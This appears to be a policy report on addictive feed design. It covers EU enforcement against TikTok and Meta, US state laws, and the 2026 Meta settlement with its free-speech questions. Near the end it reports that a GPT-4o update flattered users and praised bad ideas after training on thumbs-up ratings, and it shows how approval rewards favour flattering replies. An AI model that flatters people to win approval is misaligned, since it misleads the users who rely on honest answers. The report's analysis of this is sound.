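The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), makes companies responsible for finding and reducing the risks they create. It contains no product standard for feeds and, as Negreiro and Anaç note, does not mention addictive design.

The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess any "actual or foreseeable" harm to minors, public health or users' physical and mental well-being, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. According to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), the measures named in the law include changing a service's design and recommender system.

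The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling. The law does not require this version to be the default, and platforms can make it awkward to use. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled version.

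Smaller platforms that are open to children also have to keep them safe. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what it expects, including autoplay and push notifications that are off by default, no notifications at night and no indefinite scrolling.

Independent auditors check the largest platforms every year at the companies' expense. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study these risks, but only data that the company has collected.

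The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about addictive design and recommendation.

| Date | Platform | Preliminary finding | Changes the Commission suggests |
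|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | TikTok did not properly assess or reduce the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendation | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Meta failed in the same way over the same features | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |
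| 6 November | TikTok | The "For You" feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image | Stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to what users say they want and make the controls easier to reach |

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The Commission thought TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls took parents time and skill to use. It criticised Meta's tools on the same grounds, including those on by default for teenagers.

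The November case goes further, because it concerns what the ranking rewards. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said they knew of no regulator anywhere that had taken such action against engagement-based recommendation before. Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the case has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

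TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that it called the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate". Both companies may examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing, and neither had received a final decision on these findings by early November. The decisions could take a while longer, since earlier cases have taken a year or more, as Isola told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

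Any fine would be limited to 6% of turnover, so its size depends on whether the turnover counted is TikTok's or that of its parent company, ByteDance. Negreiro and Anaç put TikTok's turnover at more than €30 billion in 2025, which would allow a fine of about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker reports that ByteDance hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion, which would allow a fine of about $11 billion.

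The law firm Slaughter and May questions whether the Commission can force a company to redesign its product under a law that neither defines nor prohibits addictive design. The Commission's best answer is that the law covers risks to well-being and lists design changes among the remedies. But the law does not specify how much a platform must change, so a company can't know in advance what will be enough.

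The word "foreseeable" means the Commission does not have to prove that a feed has made anyone ill, only that a company neglected a risk it should have seen. The research described earlier supports the claims that personalised ranking holds attention and that feeds show people more of what they dwell on. There is much less evidence that the changes the Commission wants would improve anyone's mental health.

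### Two European proposals

The Commission has since proposed two laws that would put the term "addictive design" into the operative text of EU legislation for the first time (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). Neither is in force, because the European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to them.

The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, covers people under 18. It would ban social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, such as autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). Children aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account", controlled by a parent and limited to an hour a day. The largest platforms would have to submit a compliance plan to the European Commission and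 an outside auditor, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026).

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect consumers of all ages. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6% of turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Consumer law mostly concerns decisions to buy something, but using a free feed does not require a purchase. The proposal therefore treats the decision to continue using a service as a commercial one, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

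Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

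Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups whose *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had argued for off-by-default rules. She compares the off switch to cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the law. She notes that 58% of those who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation wanted such features to be opt-in. However, people who answer consultations are not typical consumers, and the figure excludes those who opposed action.

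The Commission's positions are hard to reconcile. In July it told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, apparently for adults too, and four months later it proposed a law under which most companies could leave them on. Meta could reasonably object to being held to a stricter standard than most companies, though the Commission could reply that a platform with hundreds of millions of users poses larger risks.

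### American state laws

Several American states have passed laws on feeds or on time spent, all of which raise free-speech questions.

| State | What the law restricts | For whom | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | "Addictive feeds" without a parent's consent, and notifications about them between midnight and 6 a.m. | Under 18 | 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules; she published a draft in September 2025 |
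| California | "Addictive feeds" without a parent's consent, and more than an hour a day on them unless a parent changes the limit | Under 18 | A federal appeals court let the rules on feeds take effect in September 2025; companies must establish users' ages from 1 January 2027 |
| Virginia | More than an hour a day on each app, unless a parent changes the limit | Under 16 | 1 January 2026, with a lawsuit by the industry group NetChoice already under way |

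New York and California law define an "addictive feed" roughly as a personalised feed. A child can still follow accounts, search, and see posts in chronological order. Neither state's ban on addictive feeds stops a platform from using infinite scroll, including in a chronological feed.

Virginia's law instead limits time and does not regulate the feed. The limit is one hour a day for each app, so a 15-year-old with five apps could use them for five hours a day.

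### What limits and defaults achieve

Few people are likely to use an optional non-personalised feed. The best figure comes from the X trial, where a quarter of participants had already chosen the chronological feed. X shows the two feeds side by side, so the share is probably lower where the option is deep in a menu. People also enjoyed TikTok less after switching to a less personalised feed, which gives them a reason to switch back.

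A weak time limit had little effect in TikTok's own tests. The app asks teenagers to enter a passcode to continue after 60 minutes. According to internal documents that NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on in October 2024, the tool cut their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok accused the lawyers behind the case of selecting misleading quotations, but a company has little reason to understate how well its own safety tool works.

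The optional limits in the *Digital Addiction* trial cut use by about 16%. One likely reason for the difference from TikTok's result is that participants had to wait until the next day for a new limit, while TikTok's users could continue straight away. But the trial involved adults, so it does not show that teenagers would respond as strongly to a stricter limit.

People keep default settings longer when they need someone else's permission to change them. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions on its Teen Accounts, which they cannot loosen without a parent's permission. Meta's figure excludes children who had registered as adults. Laws that require a parent's consent may therefore have more effect than Europe's proposed off switch, although parents who tire of arguments may give their consent.

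There is less evidence on single features. Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues at the University of Chicago asked 76 American Netflix users to turn off autoplay, and they watched less per day and in shorter sessions. But Netflix programmes are long, and the end of an episode is a natural moment to stop, which a feed of 20-second videos rarely has.

Some evidence also supports breaks. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 people who used "one sec", an app that makes them wait briefly before a chosen app opens. They gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the chosen app, and by the sixth week they were trying 37% less often than in the first. But they had installed "one sec" because they wanted to cut down. A teenager who faces a compulsory break may look for a way around it or open another app, as people did when they left Instagram in 2020.

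### Auditing the rules and evading them

Rules on feeds differ in how easily an outsider can check them and how easily a company can get around them.

| Rule on | Example | How to audit it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | No autoplay or infinite scroll by default | Open the app and look | Keep asking users to turn the feature back on, or replace it with one that works similarly |
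| Data | No profile-based feed for minors | Compare feeds of test accounts that behave differently | Treat many children as adults, or count a casual tap as a request for a topic |
| What the ranking rewards | No use of viewing time | Inspect the code, weights and logs | Reward something that closely follows viewing time |
| Outcomes | Less night-time use by minors, or no loss of well-being | Compare randomly chosen groups of users | Move use to another app, or drive away unhappy users |

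Rules on features are the easiest to check, but they become outdated quickly. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission update its provisions on addictive features without a new law. That would help, but the Commission would still be reacting to designs already in use.

Auditors can use test accounts to check compliance with a ban on profiling, as in the TikTok audit, provided the company does not recognise the accounts. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Auditors can reduce the risk of similar evasion by also collecting feeds from volunteers, whom a platform would find harder to distinguish from other users.

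Rules on what the ranking rewards come closest to a nicotine cap. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a ban on engagement-based recommendation for minors (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Such a ban would need to define engagement as more than viewing time. Suppose the platform in the earlier example stops rewarding viewing time and instead rewards the chance that a user will go on to another video. If that chance is also 0.30 for the concert and 0.70 for the icy roads, a weight of 2 restores the old scores and puts the icy roads back on top. The platform would then comply with a ban on rewarding viewing time without changing any feed.

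A rule asking platforms to rely on what users say they want is harder to game, because it brings in information that clicks do not contain. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that ranking Twitter posts by stated preferences showed users fewer angry and partisan posts, though possibly more from their own side. The study did not measure mental health. Most users seldom answer questions about their feed, so a platform would have to predict the answers, and its predictions could drift back towards whatever holds attention.

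Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that business models that depend on engagement predictably produce addictive patterns. If so, a company will keep looking for substitutes for banned signals as long as extra minutes on its feed bring extra income, and a regulator that bans one signal at a time will always be behind.

Rules on outcomes avoid this problem by leaving the design to the company and judging the result. Well-meant designs don't reliably produce good results, as with the sleep reminders that kept people up later. But if a regulator fined platforms whose users were more depressed, the cheapest response might be to drive away depressed users, including some who find support there.

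A randomised comparison would avoid that incentive. The platform would keep a randomly chosen group on a calmer feed for a year, survey it and a control group about sleep and mood, and give the data to an outside auditor. Large platforms already run experiments on their users, so the main change would be in what they measure. The one-year trial in the earlier example of slow harm needed 12,500 people, which is fewer than one in 10,000 of TikTok's about 170 million EU users. The trial would still miss any harm that spreads between friends, unless the platform changed the feed for whole towns at once.

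The auditor would need to track people's use of all of a company's apps, since Meta could otherwise cut night-time use of Instagram by sending people to Facebook. Article 29 of the Digital Fairness Act would forbid any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its digital fairness rules. That would make it easier to punish a workaround, but regulators would first have to find it, which takes access to the logs and engineers who can read the code.

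## Lawsuits, the Meta settlement and free speech

American states won their most detailed limits on a large platform by suing it, as they had sued cigarette makers in the 1990s. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion and to restrict how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook. Only the tobacco settlements were larger in the history of state consumer protection, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

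### The tobacco settlement of 1998

In the mid-1990s the states sued cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating smokers. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled first. In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers, who agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that.

The tobacco companies gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise. They also closed their joint research council and put internal documents online, in an archive that researchers still use.

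The tobacco companies paid for their settlement by raising prices. Within days they added 45 cents to the price of a packet, which had been a little over $2. Given how smokers usually respond to prices, this increase alone would have reduced smoking by about 8%. The share of American high school pupils who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, although states were also raising tobacco taxes in those years.

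The money did less for health. The agreement did not require states to spend it on prevention, and most of it went into general budgets. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American charity, has found in recent years that states spend less than 3% of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking and helping people quit.

### Meta's terms for teenagers

Four states had taken Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. They accused it of designing features that encourage compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. EFF (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the agreement, quotes its clauses at length. These are the main terms for users aged 13 to 17:

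| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook together, not counting videos of 22 minutes or longer |
| Pauses | After 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes in a day |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. except for messaging, and no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| School hours | No notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays in term time |
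| Feed | An option to see only posts from friends and followed accounts, in time order, and an option to turn off autoplay |
| Appearance | Like counts hidden by default, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit and the night-time block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The parent must first link accounts with the teenager, and then sees the usernames of the teenager's contacts and of everyone who messages the teenager. EFF objects that this gives teenagers a bad choice between strict limits and little privacy.

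Requiring a parent's permission should make the limits more effective than TikTok's passcode did. But the teenagers in TikTok's test averaged less than two hours a day on that app, so a two-hour cap would have no effect on many users.

The change to the feed is weaker, because Meta will keep personalising it unless the teenager or a supervising parent opts out, which few are likely to do. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calls the optional feed a missed opportunity and says it replaces only the home feed. If so, Reels and Explore, two parts of Instagram that Meta's own survey linked to feeling out of control, would stay personalised. Infinite scroll also remains.

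Within a year, Meta must check the age of every user in these states. A new user who has not been checked after 14 days gets a version of the teenage settings, even if they say they are an adult. The agreement limits the share of minors who may pass as adults. For age checks that Meta buys from other companies, the limit is 3% of those aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. For Meta's own methods, it is 7% and 14% after one year, and 5% and 10% after two.

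Under the last of these limits, 50 in every 1,000 15-year-olds could end up with an adult account. The true number could be much higher, because the limits don't cover children who cheat, as some in Australia have done with fake accounts. EFF also notes that the agreement doesn't limit how many adults Meta may mistake for teenagers, and gives those adults only a right to appeal.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, documents and staff, and will report to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the company does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* mentions public summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, expects that the states will have to keep the full reports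 confidential.

### Payments that depend on rivals

Meta guaranteed $12.2 billion of the $17.1 billion. The other $4.9 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap coming under similar obligations, through settlements, new laws or verified voluntary commitments, and taking on comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

The condition applies state by state. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), Minnesota would receive $307 million instead of $214 million. Meta would also cut its daily limit to one hour and extend the night-time block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. A new app could disrupt the arrangement if it gained five million teenage users who spent at least half an hour a day on it for four months.

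Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports that the tighter limits start automatically after five years. But the attorneys general of Minnesota and California say those limits depend on rivals. Minnesota's adds that the two-hour limit lasts five years, so teenagers may lose that protection in 2031 if the rivals do not agree.

Meta defends the condition by arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app will move to another. The 2020 trial supports this, since people who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps. But the condition also suits Meta, because losing teenagers to TikTok might cost it more than the extra payments, which come to about $490 million a year, or a quarter of 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

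Companies that had not signed the tobacco agreement could undercut those that had, so the agreement let signatories reduce their payments if it caused them to lose market share. The cut was 3% for each percentage point lost beyond the first two, so a loss of five points meant a cut of 9%. A state could avoid its part of the cut by passing and enforcing a law that made non-signatories put a similar sum per cigarette into an escrow account, and the states passed such laws.

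Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes Meta's condition as a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. The 1998 clause comes close, because it also gave states a financial reason to regulate companies that had not signed. But it threatened states with a loss, while Meta offers a reward. The non-signatories in 1998 were also mostly small makers of cheap cigarettes, whereas TikTok and YouTube are Meta's main rivals for teenagers' time.

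| | Cigarette makers, 1998 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment | About $8 billion a year | $1.2 to $1.7 billion a year |
| What payments depend on | Number of cigarettes sold | Whether rivals accept similar terms |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly smokers, through prices | Mostly shareholders |
| Main restrictions | Marketing | Teenagers' time, notifications and some features |
| Internal documents | Public archive | Access for the auditor |

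Meta will owe the same sum however long teenagers spend on its apps, so the payments give it no reason to make them less compelling. The states also won't lose income from these payments if teenagers scroll less, whereas their income from tobacco falls when people smoke less.

The states could again spend settlement money on unrelated purposes, as they did with tobacco. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Meta agreement lists permitted uses for the money, such as crisis lines, but doesn't require them. Massachusetts will put some of its share into its general fund. California's share is earmarked for harm to young people from social media, but its legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it.

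### Approval, TikTok and New Mexico

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers received the agreement at six in the morning and entered it as a court order the same day. According to the Daily Journal, she worried about ways round the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise them. She also doubted that the extra payments would ever fall due, but said she would not prolong the case "for a tweak". Meta will pay each of the other states only after that state's own court enters a judgment.

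TikTok settled with Alabama on 25 September, just before a trial. It will pay $116.2 million, and up to $183.8 million more if enough other states settle. Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*, reports terms much like Meta's, including a two-hour limit, a midnight to 6 a.m. block and an optional non-personalised feed. Keller considers TikTok's commitments weak compared with Meta's. That could lead to a dispute over whether they are similar enough to trigger Meta's extra payments to Alabama, which would also require YouTube and Snap to follow.

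Texas settled with Meta separately for about $1 billion, Florida is still suing, and New Mexico took its case to a verdict. New Mexico accused Meta of misleading people about how safe its apps were for children and of failing to protect children from sexual predators. Reason (2026) reported that the state asked the jury for about $2 billion in March, and the jury awarded $375 million. In August, a judge ruled on the rest of the case and ordered Meta to change some of its design and pay $567 million into a fund to reduce harm to young people.

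The two sums come to nearly $1 billion for New Mexico's roughly two million people, or about $450 a head. Minnesota will receive at most about $53 a head. New Mexico's result suggests that the other states could have won more by continuing their cases, but they could also have lost, and Meta can appeal against a judgment but not against a settlement it signed. New Mexico's $25 billion judgment against Meta came in a separate case about data privacy, so it is not evidence either way about harm to teenagers' mental health.

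### Section 230 and the design of a feed

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, so a family cannot sue YouTube over a stranger's harmful video as if YouTube had made it. Lawyers have responded by suing over how platforms are designed instead of what users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a speeding car sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the case continue because the parents blamed Snap's own design.

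The states used the same approach against Meta. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design their products. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit found it had no jurisdiction over Meta's Section 230 appeal at that stage. In June Gonzalez Rogers sent the states' case to trial.

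Infinite scroll and notifications fit this approach fairly well. Recommendation is harder, because the software is the company's but the posts belong to other people. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about it:

- In 2024 the Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. It treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover.
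- In 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. It treated arranging other people's posts as an ordinary part of publishing them.

The Third Circuit's reasoning creates a problem for the companies. If a feed is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it from regulation, but the company may lose Section 230's protection from lawsuits.

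### The First Amendment and behaviour-driven feeds

The First Amendment limits government regulation of speech, and courts apply it to editors' choices as well as writers' words. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange posts according to their own content standards, much as newspaper editors do.

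The majority left open the question of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without regard to independent content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether an algorithm expresses anything if it simply shows people what it predicts they will like.

Real feeds fall between the two. Instagram's engineers set the weights in its ranking formula by testing what brings people back, which is close to a purely behavioural feed. But platforms also remove posts that break their rules, and TikTok staff have pushed chosen videos by hand. A ban on personalised ranking has a reasonable chance of surviving if judges examine the ranking step alone, and a worse chance if they treat the whole feed as one editorial product.

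The Ninth Circuit faced this problem in September 2025, in a challenge by the industry group NetChoice to California's law on personalised feeds for minors. The court let most of the feed rules take effect because whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, and NetChoice could not establish that for all its members at once. The ruling did not settle whether the rules are constitutional, and individual companies can still challenge them.

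The same court blocked California's rule on hiding like counts from children. It held that the rule depended on the content platforms displayed and so had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a law to be the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling aim. In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, Kosseff (2026) cites this ruling to argue against the settlement, in which Meta agreed to do much the same thing.

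Warning labels raise a different objection because they make companies say something. Courts allow governments to require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product, but a claim about social media and mental health is open to dispute. In November 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked Colorado's law requiring notices to young users. Even cigarette makers won on this ground in 2012, when an appeals court threw out the first set of American picture warnings.

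In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on sites with a large share of pornography. That ruling does not easily apply to Instagram, because states may keep pornography from children but most of what is on Instagram is lawful for them to see. Lower courts struck down or blocked age laws for social media in Arkansas, Ohio and Georgia in the first half of 2025. In November, an appeals court let Florida enforce its law while the case continued.

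The strength of the evidence also affects these cases. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed small correlations and did not show that the games caused aggression. A state defending limits on personalised ranking could offer randomised trials showing that such ranking holds attention, but none showing that removing it improves mental health. Limits on late-night notifications would be easier to defend, because the state would have to show only that the notifications disturb sleep, not that they cause depression.

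### Getting by agreement what a law might not achieve

Kosseff calls the settlement jawboning, meaning government pressure on a middleman to restrict speech that the government could not restrict directly. In this view, Meta hardly consented freely, because it had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Kosseff relies on a unanimous 2024 ruling in which the Supreme Court revived the National Rifle Association's claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers and banks to stop dealing with the group.

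Supporters reply that parties to a settlement can agree to do things that a law could not make them do. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer at the Social Media Victims Law Center, told Jackson that "private parties can do what they want". Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology is more critical, but agrees that the constitutional questions are largely closed. She doubts that users have any legal way to challenge the agreement.

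The threat was probably smaller than Kosseff implies. The $1.4 trillion was Meta's own figure, and legal experts said such a penalty was unlikely, if not impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The NRA case was also different, because it involved alleged pressure on other companies over the NRA's advocacy, whereas the states sued Meta over its own conduct. A judge had also found enough in the states' claims for a jury to consider.

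Tobacco offers supporters a precedent. Cigarette makers gave up billboards in a settlement in 1998, and three years later the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules against outdoor tobacco advertising near schools, partly on First Amendment grounds. But the cigarette makers gave up their own advertising, while Meta's agreement also affects what teenagers can read and whether adults can stay anonymous, and neither group took part in the negotiations.

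The objection therefore seems strongest against the age checks and the clauses on content. Meta promised to limit teenagers' exposure to material on subjects such as drugs, eating disorders and nudity, which its own rules already restricted. State attorneys general can now enforce that promise, and EFF fears they will use it to press Meta to hide information about abortion medication or sexual health. The objection is weaker against muted notifications and pauses, which affect how the company behaves and leave every post available the next day.

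Keller adds that settlements give the public no chance to object, and Platformer argues that Congress should decide such matters. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reports that nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for stronger protections in autumn 2026. A federal law would face the same First Amendment tests as a state law, but it would bind every company.

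### Claims and questions that remain

The settlement does not release claims by individuals, school districts or other governments, and it does not let private parties sue Meta for breaking it. Hundreds of school districts and families still have cases against Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok before Gonzalez Rogers. All four companies settled with the Kentucky school district whose case was due to be tried first, and the next test case is due in February 2027. In the Los Angeles cases, Meta and YouTube are appealing against the K.G.M. verdict, and an appeal court could use the case to decide how far Section 230 protects the design of platforms.

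The settlement also ended a trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to give evidence. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that she would have preferred the trial to continue so the public could hear more about what Meta knew. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that Meta may go on collecting the behavioural data it uses to hold teenagers' attention.

TikTok's new limits could also lead to better evidence. They cover teenagers in Alabama but not, so far, in neighbouring Georgia and Mississippi, so researchers could compare how sleep and mood change on each side of the border. The comparison would have to start soon, before other states settle, and be very large to detect effects as small as those in the trials of quitting.

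## Chatbots and other personalised persuasion

The feeds described so far select from existing posts, while a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes new text for each user, who may be the only person to read it. Both can be personalised persuasion services, which select or generate content for one person in order to influence what that person does or believes.

### Selecting content and generating it

A feed can only show what people have already posted, even if none of it would keep a particular lonely 15-year-old watching. A chatbot can write new replies for that user. It also gets better information about its user, because TikTok has to infer unhappiness from what someone lingers on, whereas a chatbot's user may say outright that they are unhappy. Some assistants also store earlier conversations and use them later.

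Generated content is harder for outsiders to study, because two people who ask the same question may get different answers and neither answer is public. However, users mostly choose the subject of a conversation with a chatbot, which they cannot do in a feed.

Companies that run chatbots have some of the same reasons to hold attention as social media companies, including advertising. OpenAI introduced advertisements to ChatGPT in early 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them and they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which puts ChatGPT's audience at over 1.2 billion people a week. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports a test of advertisements that appear while the user waits for an answer. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer search queries directly, also carry advertisements, according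 to *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026). Google's Gemini app did not yet have any in early December, but *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that Google plans to use conversations to detect when someone wants to buy something.

In September OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents, described in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors, somewhat like talking to a salesperson.

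A company that sells subscriptions still has a reason to encourage use, because people who rarely use a service tend to cancel it. Subscriptions seem safer because the fee is fixed and the company pays for the computing power used in each reply. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each reply costs the company half a cent. If a share r of subscribers renews each month, the average subscriber makes 1/(1 − r) payments.

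| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Replies a month | 300 | 1,000 |
| Monthly profit | $18.50 | $15.00 |
| Chance of renewing each month | 80% | 90% |
| Average number of payments | 5 | 10 |
| Total profit | $92.50 | $150.00 |

In this invented case, the heavy user is worth more to the company, even though they cost more to serve. The company therefore gains from daily use, but it has no reason to prolong a conversation once the habit is established.

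### Training on approval

Even a company that earned nothing from attention could produce a chatbot that pleases people more than it helps them. Companies train chatbots to give replies that score well, and part of the score can come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

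The arithmetic is the same as in a feed. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training scores each reply by its quality plus a weight times its chance of a thumbs-up. An honest reply has a quality score of 0.8 and a 30% chance of approval, while a flattering one has a quality score of 0.5 and a 70% chance. With a weight of 0.5, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 0.95 to 0.85. With a weight of 1, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.20 to 1.10.

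OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Its automated checks looked good, and the users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Instagram's engineers also set ranking weights by live tests, and such a test cannot detect harm if it measures only whether people respond well. People noticed the GPT-4o update's flattery within days because it was so crude. Nobody measured how the update affected users, and a subtler version could stay in use for much longer.

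### Emotional reliance

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. People also confide in general assistants, and researchers have studied both kinds of chatbot.

In the best-known trial, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on participants' loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent.

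The most noticed result was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may simply have chatted more. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial could not show how they would have fared without one.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that did include people without a companion. Researchers asked 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming. This is some evidence against calling companions inherently addictive, although a trial of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or larger.

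The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. This fits the displacement account of feeds, but nearly two thirds of the original group were missing from the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, which helps only if their model of who dropped out is right. The result could also arise if people who were becoming withdrawn for other reasons turned to the app.

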